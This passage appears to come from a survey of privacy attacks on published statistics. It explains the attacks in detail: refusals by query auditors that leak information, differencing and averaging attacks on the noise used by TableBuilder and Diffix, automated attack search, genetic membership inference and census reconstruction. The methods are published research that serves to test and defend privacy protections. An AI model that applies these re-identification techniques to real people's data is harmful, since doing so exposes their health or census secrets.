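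An auditor that keeps no record of its refusals is even easier to exploit. In a second example, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from narrowing any number to a range of width 1. The system refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers. The sum would narrow them that far only if it were at most 1 or at least 199, so both numbers must be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user next asks for the sum of the second and third numbers. The auditor finds no earlier answers that could make this risky, so the system answers 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

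### Refusing without looking at the answer

These attacks work because the auditor looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013; journal version of a 2005 paper) proposes simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides using only the questions so far and the answers to the earlier ones. The user already knows these and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

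A simple auditor of this kind checks every answer consistent with the earlier ones and refuses if any of them would expose someone. Once the system has reported that max(a, b, c) is 9, max(a, b) could be 9 or any lower number. A lower number would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses, even if a is 9 and the true answer would be harmless.

The drawback is that the system refuses many questions it could have answered safely. If each of the three people is equally likely to be the top earner, the true answer would have exposed c only a third of the time, so two in three of these refusals are unnecessary.

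Totals can require far fewer refusals. If salaries could be any number, whether a set of totals reveals one person's salary depends only on who is in each group. An auditor can therefore decide whether to answer without looking at the salaries, so its refusals reveal nothing about them. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor for totals needs few refusals on a large database. The auditor still can't answer every query, because in a database of 10,000 people, 10,000 totals that users couldn't calculate from one another would be enough to work out every salary.

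The method fails when the data can take only a few values. Suppose the system reports that exactly one of the patients Ann, Bob and Carl has diabetes, exactly one of Bob and Dee, and exactly one of Ann and Dee. Salary totals for the same three groups wouldn't reveal anyone's salary. But each patient either has diabetes or doesn't. If Ann had it, Dee wouldn't, so Bob would, and the first group would contain two people with diabetes. Ann therefore doesn't have diabetes, which means that Dee does, Bob doesn't and Carl does.

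A strict simulatable auditor would have to refuse every question of this kind, including the first, because the number of diabetics in any group could be zero or the whole group, and either answer would reveal the diagnosis of everyone in it. A usable system has to accept some chance of exposure, and Nabar and colleagues describe auditors that use probabilities to judge partial disclosures. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, the auditor instead works out what each refusal reveals and takes that into account in later decisions.

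Neither approach makes auditing practical for every kind of query. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork objects that monitoring queries is computationally infeasible and that refusing to answer one can itself disclose information.

Refusals can also leak information outside databases, because people can learn from what a system chooses to withhold. Suppose Alice phones the addiction clinic and asks about Neil. If the receptionist says "We have no such patient" about strangers and "I can't discuss that" about patients, the second reply confirms that Neil was treated there. To avoid this, the receptionist has to say "I can't discuss that" about everyone, whether or not they are patients. Similarly, if an AI provider hid a reasoning trace only when it matched something in the training data, the missing trace would reveal the match to outsiders.

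## Noise in online query systems: TableBuilder and Diffix

To avoid refusals, an operator can answer most questions and add random noise to each answer. If the noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, large counts stay useful and subtracting one count from another becomes less reliable, but the errors cancel out when someone averages the answers.

Suppose a system adds fresh noise with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 2 to every answer. One answer is too noisy to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1. But averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of answers, so if a user asks the same question 100 times, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2. Rounding that average to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 99% of the time.

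The usual fix is to make the noise repeatable. The system uses a pseudo-random generator, a program that always turns the same input into the same random-looking number, so a user who repeats a question gets the same answer. If the input is only the wording of the question, the user can get different noise for the same people by asking for those "aged 20 to 29" and then for those "aged 20 or over and under 30". To prevent this, the system can calculate the noise from the set of people the question selects. The Australian Bureau of Statistics built its TableBuilder tool this way, and the commercial system Diffix used a more elaborate version, but researchers found ways around both.

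### TableBuilder's repeatable noise

The Bureau launched Census TableBuilder in August 2009 to let people design their own tables of census counts. Marley and Leaver explain in *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables* that the Bureau designed its noise to counter repeated requests and differencing.

Each census record has a permanent random number, called its key. When a user requests a table, TableBuilder combines the keys of everyone in a cell into one key for the cell. It uses that key and the true count to find a small whole number in a fixed lookup table, then adds the number to the count. The same people always produce the same key, so they get the same noise however the user describes them. The values in the lookup table average zero and stay within set limits, so users know each count is close to the truth. TableBuilder also suppresses small counts, and according to the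 Australian Bureau of Statistics' *QuickStats, Community Profiles and DataPacks User Guide*, counts of 1 or 2 never appear in census output.

### When two answers match

Repeatable noise stops simple averaging, but it also helps an attacker tell whether two questions select the same people. Suppose Alice wants to know whether Neil told the census that he needs help with everyday tasks, and she knows that he is the only beekeeper in his suburb. She asks how many residents need help, and then how many residents who aren't beekeepers need help. If Neil doesn't need help, both questions select the same people, so TableBuilder adds the same noise and the answers match. If he does, only the first group includes him, and the two groups get separate noise. Different answers therefore prove that Neil needs help.

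Matching answers are weaker evidence because they can occur by chance. If the noise is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, four of the 25 combinations for two groups exactly hide the missing person, so the answers would match 16% of the time even if Neil needed help. Alice can repeat the test with other facts that single him out. Three matches in a row would happen only about 0.4% of the time if he needed help.

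In *QuerySnout*, Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) tested this attack, which they credit to Rinott and colleagues, on a simplified copy of TableBuilder. They assigned each target's secret at random, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 76% and 78% of the time on two datasets from the US Census Bureau, but only 57% of the time on a smaller insurance dataset, probably because the system suppressed more of the answers. An attack by Chipperfield and colleagues relies mainly on the noise limit. If the noise never exceeds 2 in either direction, two answers about the same people can't differ by 5, so a difference of 5 proves that someone is missing from one of them. Only one of the 25 combinations of noise values produces that difference. In other cases the attack falls back on averages, and overall it was right only 53% to 62% of the time.

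### Averaging over different groups

In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) average out the noise without repeating a question, by asking about different groups whose true counts add up to the same total.

Asghar's *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* gives the example of a suburb with 301 men in seven age groups, including three men aged 70 to 79. TableBuilder would suppress that count of three. The attacker first splits the men into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over. The true counts are 267 and 34, and TableBuilder might return 269 and 33, which add up to 302. The attacker then splits the men at 50 instead. The true counts are 167 and 134, and TableBuilder might return 166 and 132, which add up to 298. Each of the four groups is a different set of people, so each gets its own noise, but both pairs have a true total of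 301.

There are 63 ways to divide seven age groups in two, and the attacker can put any group that TableBuilder would suppress in the same half as a larger one. The average sum of the two halves' counts approaches 301 as the attacker tries more divisions. Repeating this without the 70 to 79 group gives 298, so there are three men in the suppressed cell.

If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the error in the sum of two counts has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 100 splits reduces it to 0.2, just as 100 repeats did with fresh noise. Seven age groups allow fewer than 100 splits, but each extra category roughly doubles the number, and 12 categories allow 2,047.

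Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on an artificial dataset instead of the real census, for ethical reasons. They queried it through an interface to TableBuilder's algorithm, with noise of up to 2 in either direction. They tried to recover the number of people with each of the 107 possible values of one characteristic. With 100 queries per value, they got 104 counts exactly right, and the other three were off by one. With 400, they got all 107 right. These included 56 true zeros and six small counts that the system had suppressed, which ordinary users can't tell from true zeros.

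They also tried to recover the number of people of each age in an extract of 32,561 records from US census data. This table shows the share of counts they recovered exactly, averaged over 100 runs:

| Largest noise | 100 queries per age | 200 queries | 400 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

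The attack also first used 2,000 queries to find a total that all the later subtractions shared. More noise slows the attack, but noise kept below a fixed limit can't stop it. To keep the average uncertain by about one person, the noise on each answer has to grow with the square root of the number of queries. That means a standard deviation of 5 for 100 queries and 50 for 10,000, and an error of 50 would make the counts for a small suburb useless.

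Keeping TableBuilder's noise limit secret wouldn't help much. The number of men plus the number of women minus the number of people should be zero, but TableBuilder adds separate noise to all three counts. If the result is 13, at least one of the counts must be off by 5 or more. By repeating this calculation for different groups, Asghar and Kaafar could find a limit of 5 with more than 95% probability after requesting 200 small tables. They recommend publishing the limit, since honest users need it to judge how accurate the figures are.

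### The Bureau's response

Asghar and Kaafar reported the attack to the Bureau, which told them it would cap each user's queries, give unregistered guests less detailed data, and monitor the logs. In public it was more dismissive, calling the claims "incorrect and alarmist" in its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019). The Bureau said that nobody could reconstruct the whole census from TableBuilder because the tool doesn't contain the whole census, and that the researchers had ignored its registration process and its checks on how people use the tool. A month later, in *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019), it said that it had taken measures to address the "theoretical vulnerability", and that it hadn't told the researchers about all of its safeguards. According to iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*, a spokesperson said there was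 no evidence of harm to anyone's privacy.

The Bureau is right that the experiment tested only the noise. At 400 queries per value, recovering all 107 counts takes more than 40,000 queries, which a cap or an alert analyst might well stop. But an attacker who wants one cell needs only a few hundred, and Asghar and Kaafar point out that a safe cap is hard to choose when 100 queries per value already remove most of the noise. Monitoring is also hard because an attacker can mix the splits with ordinary queries or divide the population into three parts instead of two.

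The Bureau could instead have made each total the sum of its published cells. The attack works because TableBuilder adds separate noise to the total. With summed totals, every split by age would give the same answer. However, the errors in the cells would accumulate, so a total of 20 cells would have an error more than four times as large as that of one cell. The attacker could also still compare the sum over ages with the sums over occupations or birthplaces. The Bureau chose more accurate totals. TableBuilder originally adjusted its tables to make them add up, but the Bureau's user guide says that this step was dropped for the 2016 census. Two years after the dispute, in *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021), the Bureau still told users that TableBuilder adds noise to the true total.

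### Diffix's layers of noise

The startup Aircloak and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems developed Diffix to stand between an analyst and a database and answer unlimited questions with little noise. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues report in *When the Signal is in the Noise* (2018) that its customers included Telefonica and Cisco. According to Aircloak, the French data protection authority had found that Diffix anonymised data to the standard European law requires.

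Diffix adds two layers of noise for each condition in a query, such as "aged 47". The static layer depends only on the text of the condition, so it is the same in every query with that text. The dynamic layer also depends on the set of people who match the whole query. Aircloak called this design "sticky noise". Each layer has a standard deviation of 1, so a query with three conditions gets six layers with a combined standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. Diffix also suppresses answers about very small groups, using a threshold that varies randomly around four.

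Gadotti and colleagues found that an attacker can cancel many of these layers by subtraction. Suppose Alice knows five facts about Neil, including his age, that together fit nobody else in a hospital's database. She wants to know whether he has HIV, so she asks for two counts:

- patients without HIV who match the four facts other than age
- patients without HIV who match those four facts and aren't 47

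She then subtracts the smaller group's answer from the larger group's. The static layers for the five conditions the questions share cancel because the wording is the same. If Neil has HIV, neither group includes him, so both questions select the same people and the dynamic layers for the shared conditions cancel too. Only the two layers for "not 47" remain, and the difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. If Neil doesn't have HIV, he is in the larger group only, so the difference has a mean of 1. The ten dynamic layers for the shared conditions then don't cancel, and together with the two layers for "not 47" they give a variance of 12.

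Alice can therefore learn more from how widely the differences vary than from the missing person. A difference of 6 is more than 1,000 times as likely if Neil doesn't have HIV. A difference of 0.3 is about 2.4 times as likely if he does, which is weak evidence by itself. But Alice can build four more pairs of queries by leaving out each of the other four facts in turn instead of his age, and another five pairs by asking about patients who do have HIV. She then has ten differences from 20 queries and can multiply their likelihoods.

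Gadotti and colleagues identified the secret about 90% of the time, using five known facts, on an artificial dataset designed to suit the attack. On four more realistic datasets, they were right only 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Diffix suppressed many of the answers, which left them fewer differences to compare. The attack also assumes that the attacker can somehow check that the known facts fit only the target.

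### Conditions that change nothing

Their second method, the cloning attack, avoids most of these problems. It adds dummy conditions that don't change who matches. For example, if a question is already limited to people aged 23, adding "not retired" probably excludes nobody, but Diffix still adds two layers of noise for it.

Alice adds the same dummy condition to both of her questions and subtracts as before. If Neil has HIV, both questions still select the same people, so the dummy's noise layers cancel and the difference stays the same. If he doesn't, the dummy's dynamic layers differ between the two questions, so the difference changes with each new dummy. Alice tries ten dummies and measures how much the difference varies. Because Diffix rounds its answers, the difference varies slightly in both cases, so Gadotti and colleagues used several dummies at once to make the larger changes easier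 to detect.

The attack also checks that Diffix hasn't suppressed the answers and that the known facts probably fit only one person, or only people with the same secret. It correctly identified the secret for 87% to 97% of all the records tested in the four datasets, with a median of 304 queries per person. A faster version used at most 32 queries. It attacked only 55% of people, but was correct for about 92% of them.

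To rule out the possibility that the attack worked by predicting secrets from other known facts about a person, Gadotti and colleagues replaced the secrets in one dataset with coin flips, which nothing else in a record could predict. The attack did about as well as before, so the information must have come from Diffix's answers.

Dummy conditions are hard to block. Diffix would have to test whether removing each condition changes the group, which is slow. Ignoring dummy conditions would also reveal something about the data. If Diffix always ignored "not aged 15", for example, a user could infer that nobody in the database is 15.

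### Aircloak's reply and changes

Aircloak responded to the first attack within a week of publication. It accepted that the attack worked but said that real datasets rarely met the necessary conditions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the cloning attack, which relies on conditions that datasets meet far more often and automatically checks whether they hold.

Aircloak also paid outsiders to look for flaws, in two bounty programmes. These programmes and other work produced more attacks. In one, a membership test, Pyrgelis and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether a person's movements were in a location database behind Diffix. The classifier correctly detected 50 of the 62 people who were in the data, but it needed about 32,000 queries per person and a full record of the person's movements. Another attack reconstructed a whole column of secret values by using mathematical functions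 in Diffix's query language to select random-looking groups of people. Aircloak restricted those functions.

Stevanoski and colleagues also report that Diffix began to refuse conditions such as "not 47" on any characteristic that was nearly unique to each person, and allowed them only for common values of other characteristics. It also began calculating the dynamic noise differently. The latest version they describe, Elm, doesn't let users filter records by conditions. This blocks every known attack of the kind Gadotti and colleagues developed, but Stevanoski and colleagues say it also makes Diffix much less useful for general analysis.

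### Automating the search for attacks

People found all of these attacks by studying how each system worked, which can take months. Creţu and colleagues wrote QuerySnout, a program that finds attacks without a description of how the noise works. It needs a copy of the system's software, a dataset similar to the private one, and some facts that single out the target.

An attack in QuerySnout consists of 100 questions and a rule for combining the answers. The program starts with 100 random sets of questions. To score a set, it creates thousands of practice datasets in which the target's secret is randomly 0 or 1, puts each behind its own copy of the system, and asks the set's questions. It then fits a simple statistical model that predicts the secret from the answers. The program keeps the sets that predict best and makes small random changes to them, such as copying a question or replacing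 "aged 47" with "not aged 47". It repeats this for up to 200 rounds.

QuerySnout's attacks on Diffix were right 78% to 80% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% for the first attack by Gadotti and colleagues. Its attacks on the simplified TableBuilder were right about 85% of the time on all three datasets, including the insurance data, where Rinott's attack had barely beaten guessing. The Diffix comparison leaves out the cloning attack, which did better but requires a person to think of dummy conditions. Nearly all of QuerySnout's success came from pairs of queries that differ by one person, so it had rediscovered differencing and found better ways to combine the results.

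QuerySnout's accuracy fell only slowly when the number of queries was capped. With ten queries instead of 100, it was still right 69% of the time against Diffix on one census dataset. When the attacker knew the entire dataset except the target's secret, the full version was right 88% to 92% of the time against Diffix and 97% to 99% against TableBuilder.

QueryCheetah, a program by Stevanoski and colleagues, is 18 times faster. It works on one set of questions at a time and repeatedly replaces the least useful question with a random one. This speed let them attack every suitable record in a dataset, and the attack's accuracy varied by tens of percentage points from one person to another. A system that looks fairly safe on average can therefore still expose some people. They also adapted the program to test membership, and it was right 74% to 81% of the time.

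Stevanoski and colleagues also used QueryCheetah to test Aircloak's repairs to Diffix. On one census dataset, the attacks it found against Diffix without the repairs were right 80% of the time. With the repairs on, the same attacks were right 73% of the time. A new search with the repairs on found attacks that were right 75% of the time. On the insurance data, the repairs made almost no difference.

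Noise without a mathematical proof protects only against the attacks its designers have tried. The Bureau had planned for repeated requests and differencing, but Asghar and Kaafar defeated its protections by combining averaging with subtraction. Each repair to Diffix likewise blocked particular queries but left others for attackers to find. Noise with a proven bound limits every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. Creţu and colleagues tested QuerySnout on a simple system of this kind, at a setting where the best possible attack is right about 70% of the time. QuerySnout was right about 64% of the time.

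## Genetic summary statistics: detecting who took part in a study

In the attacks on TableBuilder and Diffix, the attacker chose the queries. Genetic studies used to publish so many averages that an outsider could test whether someone had taken part without submitting any queries. Blanking small counts would not have helped, because each average covered hundreds or thousands of people.

Researchers use genome-wide association studies to look for genetic differences linked to a disease. They collect DNA from people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls). A chip reads each person's DNA at several hundred thousand positions, known as SNPs, where people commonly differ by a single letter. Each SNP usually comes in two versions, A and B. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a person's share of A is 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers average these shares separately for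 cases and controls, and a SNP where the two averages differ may lie near a gene that affects the disease.

Before 2008, researchers often published these averages but withheld individual genotypes, assuming that averaging hid the participants. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues point out in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) that membership in the case group reveals a diagnosis.

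### Adding up tiny shifts

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, designed their test mainly for forensic scientists, who may want to know whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample left by many people. It works on published averages too. At each SNP, the test compares a person's share of A with the study's average and with the average in a reference population:

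D = |person − reference| − |person − study|

D is positive when the person is nearer to the study average than to the reference average. Suppose the average frequency of A is 40% in the reference population and 42% in the study. Someone with two copies of A is 60 points from the reference and 58 from the study, so D is +2 points. For someone with no copies, the distances are 40 and 42, so D is −2 points. The test averages D over all SNPs and divides by the error expected from chance. Someone who isn't in the study should score around zero, and a participant should score well above it.

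A slightly different score makes it easier to see why this works. At one SNP, let y be the person's share of A, p the population average, and M the average of the n people in the study. Someone who takes part moves M by (y − p)/n. In a study of 1,000 people with p = 40%, a participant with two copies of A raises the average by 0.06 percentage points. Chance differences in who else took part typically move it by about 1.1 points, so a single SNP gives almost no evidence of whether someone took part.

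The score at each SNP is (y − p)(M − p)/v, where v is the variance of y across the population. For a non-participant, y − p and M − p are unrelated, so the score averages zero. For a participant, M − p includes (y − p)/n, so the score includes (y − p)²/(nv), which averages 1/n. In both cases, the score has a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

Over m independent SNPs, a participant's expected total grows to m/n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to √(m/n). The gap between participants and everyone else, in standard deviations, is therefore

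(m/n) ÷ √(m/n) = √(m/n)

With m = 10,000 and n = 1,000, participants average 10, other people average 0, and the standard deviation is about 3.2. The two averages are therefore about 3.2 standard deviations apart.

Visscher and Hill derived this dependence on m/n in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (2009), and rescaled the score so that participants average 1 and unrelated people average 0. A participant's parent, child or full sibling averages 0.5, so an attacker can use one person's DNA to detect that a close relative took part.

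The attacker needs the target's genotype, or a relative's, and a good estimate of p at every SNP. The estimate usually comes from a reference group with the same ancestry as the study, which has its own sampling errors. If the group has n* members, m/n is multiplied by n*/(n + n*). With a reference group of 1,000, the gap in the example falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 2.2. Without a reference group, the attacker can hardly tell which of the study's averages are unusual.

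### Testing the method on mixed DNA

Homer and colleagues tried their test on eight kinds of DNA mixture. Most of the people they looked for came from HapMap, a public catalogue of genotypes. One mixture contained equal amounts of DNA from 41 people, and another contained equal amounts from 47. Four more combined those pools with DNA from another 184 people, and in the most diluted versions each HapMap person supplied about 0.1% of the total. The last two mixtures each contained DNA from two people, one of whom supplied 10% of the total in one mixture and 1% in the other.

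Using about 500,000 SNPs, the test identified every contributor tested in the larger mixtures, with no false positives. It distinguished contributors from other people about as well with 50,000 SNPs. In the two-person mixtures, the only false positives were relatives of the contributors. Homer and colleagues also simulated mixtures of up to 1,000 people, using genotypes from 1,423 volunteers. With 50,000 SNPs and a nominal false-positive rate below one in a million, they could detect someone who contributed a thousandth of the DNA. This is consistent with the formula, since √(50,000/1,000) is about 7.

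Homer and colleagues found no false positives, but their choice of non-members made false positives less likely. They used the HapMap people who weren't in a mixture as its reference group, then tested those same people as non-members. Someone in the reference group pulls its average towards their own genotype, so they appear closer to the reference in the test. Bruce Weir (2009), in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, notes that a person may be in the study, in the reference group, or in neither. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, point out that everyone tested in the experiments was in one of the two groups, although most people an attacker might test would be in neither.

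### False positives and mismatched groups

Braun and colleagues ran the missing experiment on 2,287 women from a breast cancer study. They set aside 100 cases and 100 controls, calculated averages for the remaining 1,045 cases and 1,042 controls, and used the test to place each woman in one group, the other, or neither. They also tested 180 people from HapMap, half of them Americans of European descent, like the women in the study, and half Yoruba. This table shows how often the test put people in one of the two groups:

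| People tested | About 481,000 SNPs, nominal 5% false positives | 50,000 SNPs, nominal 5% | 50,000 SNPs, much stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the two groups | 99.8% | 96.3% | 36.3% |
| Women set aside from the same study | 69% | 21% | 0.5% |
| HapMap, European descent | 94% | 54% | 0% |
| HapMap, Yoruba | 100% | 96% | 2% |

Only the first row contains true positives. With all the SNPs, a threshold meant to flag 5% of outsiders flagged 69% of them, even though these outsiders came from the same study.

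One cause is that people inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so half a million SNPs contain far fewer than half a million independent pieces of evidence. The test treats them as independent, so it underestimates how much scores vary by chance. Using fewer, more widely spaced SNPs reduces this error.

Mismatched ancestry is a separate problem, and it gets worse with more data. Suppose outsiders are closer to the study's average than to the reference group's by 0.01 standard deviations of D at each SNP. Over 481,000 SNPs, that moves their test scores by 0.01 × √481,000, or about 7 standard errors, so almost all of them look like participants. Visscher and Hill calculate that a reference group loses most of its value when the share of genetic variation between its population and the study's approaches 1/(2n), where n is the number of people in the study. For a study of 1,000 people, that is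 0.05%. Tests on language models can fail in the same way if the members and non-members are different kinds of text.

Homer's test can also produce false positives when the study and the reference group differ in size. In simulations by Visscher and Hill, it flagged 99.4% of non-participants when the study had 1,000 people and the reference group had 100. The larger group's average is nearer to the population's, so almost everyone seems closer to the study. Visscher and Hill's version of the test, which accounts for the sizes of both groups, flagged 6.5%.

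Because of these errors, a positive result is weak evidence that a stranger took part. Braun and colleagues calculate that, even with the second column's rates for women from the same study, an attacker must already be 66% sure that someone took part for a positive result to raise that confidence to 90%.

The attack is much stronger if the attacker already knows that someone took part and wants to know whether they were a case or a control. Researchers choose cases and controls from the same population, so each group is a well-matched reference for the other. With all the SNPs, the test put 2,083 of the 2,087 women in the right group. If a woman told her neighbours that she had joined the study, anyone who knew this and had her genetic data, or a relative's, could have worked out whether she had breast cancer.

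### How many averages are safe to publish

Braun and colleagues showed that Homer's test makes mistakes, but a better test might make fewer. Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues (2009), in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, looked for the best possible one. If a study publishes exact averages, an attacker who knows the population averages can calculate how probable the published ones are if the target took part and if they didn't. The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that a test based on the ratio of these probabilities catches at least as many members as any other test with the same false-positive rate. Researchers can therefore work out in advance how well any attack of this kind could do.

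A talk on this work, *Genomic Privacy and the Limits of Individual Detection in a Pool* (2012), recommended publishing only common SNPs that are independent of one another. It also presented SecureGenome, a program that chooses which SNPs a study can safely release. According to *On Finding Needles in Genetic Haystacks* (2009), a blog post by the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the analysis found that a study of 1,000 people could release up to 10,000 data points with little risk.

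Those are the numbers in the example above, where participants stood 3.2 standard deviations apart from everyone else. Whether the risk is little depends on how many false positives the attacker will accept. The formula gives these approximate shares of participants caught:

| False-positive rate | Population averages known exactly | Reference group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 20% |
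| One in a million | 6% | 0.6% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, searching a million genotypes would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Someone who already suspects that a particular neighbour took part can accept that rate, so publishing summary statistics for 10,000 SNPs is not safe against every attacker.

Publishing more SNPs helps the attacker only up to a point. Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome contains the equivalent of about 50,000 independent SNPs, however many a chip reads. Even if the attacker knows the population averages exactly, the gap between participants and non-participants is then at most about 7 standard deviations for a study of 1,000 people, 2.2 for 10,000 and 0.7 for 100,000. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test would identify nearly everyone in the first study, about 70% in the second and about 17% in the third. Genetic studies have grown, and Bacanu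 (2017) argues in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies* that summary data from contemporary studies are unlikely to threaten participants' privacy. Studies of rare diseases can't recruit enough people to have this protection.

### Adding noise to the averages

All of these calculations assume that the study publishes exact averages. In *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (2015), Dwork, Smith and colleagues proved that an attack can succeed even when measurement error or deliberate noise makes the averages inaccurate. The attack needs only one reference person. The attacker measures how closely the target's genotype matches the published averages, does the same for the reference person, and concludes that the target took part if the target's match is closer by more than a set threshold.

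The proof that false accusations are rare doesn't depend on how the study produced its averages. If the target and the reference person are two random people from the same population who weren't in the study, neither is expected to match the averages better than the other. The attack therefore still needs a reference from the target's population, though one person is enough.

An attacker with so little outside information needs many more averages, on the order of n² instead of n. A study of 1,000 people would require about a million independent averages, many more than the genome can provide. A larger reference group reduces the number. If the published averages are off by up to 5 percentage points, an attacker with about 100 reference people needs around 10,000 SNPs to trace someone in a study of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

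At that level of accuracy, the attack by Dwork and colleagues is guaranteed to trace only about 100 of the 1,000 participants. No general attack can guarantee more, because the study might have published the averages of 100 randomly chosen participants. Those averages would be accurate enough to meet the condition but would reveal nothing about the other 900.

Gaucher and colleagues explain why researchers can't design a study's noise to defeat the attack by splitting a participant's average score into two parts. The first comes from the gap between the study's true averages and the population's, which exists because the study sampled particular people. The second comes from any distortion the researchers add. To cancel the first part, the distortion would have to move each average back towards the population's, but the researchers have data only on their own participants and can't tell which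 direction that is. If they had good outside estimates of the population averages, they could publish those instead, but those estimates would contain no information about the disease.

Researchers can still hide who took part in a study by adding enough noise to each average. The error has to be roughly √m/n standard deviations of one person's value, where m is the number of SNPs and n is the number of people in the study. Differential privacy can be achieved with about the same amount of noise as it takes to stop the attack. With 10,000 SNPs and 1,000 people, the error is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 3 to 4 percentage points for a common SNP. Noise of that size would hide many of the small differences between cases and controls that researchers look for in these studies.

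Real genomes are a further difficulty for the attacker, because these proofs assume that SNPs are independent or that the attacker knows how they are correlated. Gaucher and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Haghifam, Smith and Ullman for normally distributed data with unknown correlations. With such data, an attacker may need a reference group larger than the study, depending on how accurate the averages are.

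### NIH restricts access, then restores it

In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded to Homer's test by moving summary results from open to controlled access, so researchers had to apply to see them. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also restricted access.

NIH reversed its decision for most studies in November 2018. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green 2018), a post co-written by the then director of NIH's genome institute, gives the reasons. Summary results help researchers work out which genetic variants contribute to disease, and NIH had concluded after two public consultations that the risk to participants was low. Journals and other public databases had kept publishing such results throughout the restriction. NIH also knew of no one who had used them to match a person to a study, except in research demonstrating that this was possible.

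The lack of known cases is a weak argument for open access, since an attacker who learned a neighbour's diagnosis this way would have little reason to announce it. The growth in study size is a better argument. It also supports the exceptions NIH kept for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. These studies are often small, which makes √(m/n) large, and people in an isolated community may already know who took part. According to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018), the institution that submits a study decides whether it is sensitive. If it is, researchers must request access to the full dataset to see the summary results.

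A proposal from NIH (2025) would tighten its rules by requiring controlled access for individual genomic data, with narrow exceptions, but it lists genomic summary results among the data that "typically should not be controlled". Institutions would still have to consider whether these results could stigmatise people or make them easier to identify. The public comment period closed in March 2026. As of late August, NIH's web page for its 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy, which the 2018 decision updated, listed no replacement.

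## The United States census: reconstruction and differential privacy

A membership test shows whether one person's record went into a set of published averages. An attacker with enough accurate statistics can also recover most of the records, which is called database reconstruction. The US Census Bureau found that its 2010 tables allowed this, and protected its 2020 census with differential privacy. In June 2026 the US government banned the Bureau from using that method, or any other random noise, in new statistics.

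### Too many accurate answers

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general limit on what a database can safely answer. Take a database that holds one secret for each of n people, such as 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. A user can name any group and ask how many of its members have diabetes. The operator can add noise in any way, as long as every answer is within E of the true count. A user who asks about every possible group can then rebuild the database with

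number of wrong entries ≤ 4E

The attacker looks for any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true database fits. Suppose the attacker's list wrongly gives a 0 to some people who have diabetes. One of the questions was about exactly those people. Their true count is the size of the group, and their count in the attacker's list is 0. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people wrongly get a 1, so the list has at most 4E errors in all.

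If an attacker asks about every possible group within a database of 10,000 people and the answers have errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the entries right. Nobody could ask that many questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version. If the errors are well below √n, where n is the number of people, the attacker needs only a number of random groups that grows slightly faster than n. Neither proof depends on how the operator generates the noise, so to defeat the attack the operator has to answer fewer questions or accept larger errors.

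### Turning tables into people

Exact tables are the easiest case, because E is 0. Suppose an office publishes three tables for a street with four residents:

- residents by age and sex: one boy, one man and two women
- Hispanic residents by age: one child and one adult
- Hispanic residents by sex: one male and one female

No table combines all three characteristics. But let b, m and w be the numbers of Hispanic boys, men and women. There are no girls, so the tables give these equations:

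b = 1
m + w = 1
b + m = 1

The only solution is b = 1, m = 0 and w = 1. The residents are therefore a Hispanic boy, a non-Hispanic man, a Hispanic woman and a non-Hispanic woman. Anyone who knows the man can now tell how the census recorded his ethnicity. A larger area has more unknowns, but it also has more tables, and standard software can search for whole-number solutions.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

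The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. It protected the underlying records mainly by swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households. It then published tables for areas as small as a census block, which can have a single resident. The Bureau considered the swapped records themselves too risky to release. Outside researchers could get only a 10% sample, which had further protections and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

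Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the tables revealed those records. Most of the team were current or former Bureau staff. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, covering sex, age, race and ethnicity in blocks and in census tracts, which are groups of blocks. For populated areas, these tables contain about 5 billion statistics that can't be calculated from the others, or about 16 for each of the country's 309 million residents.

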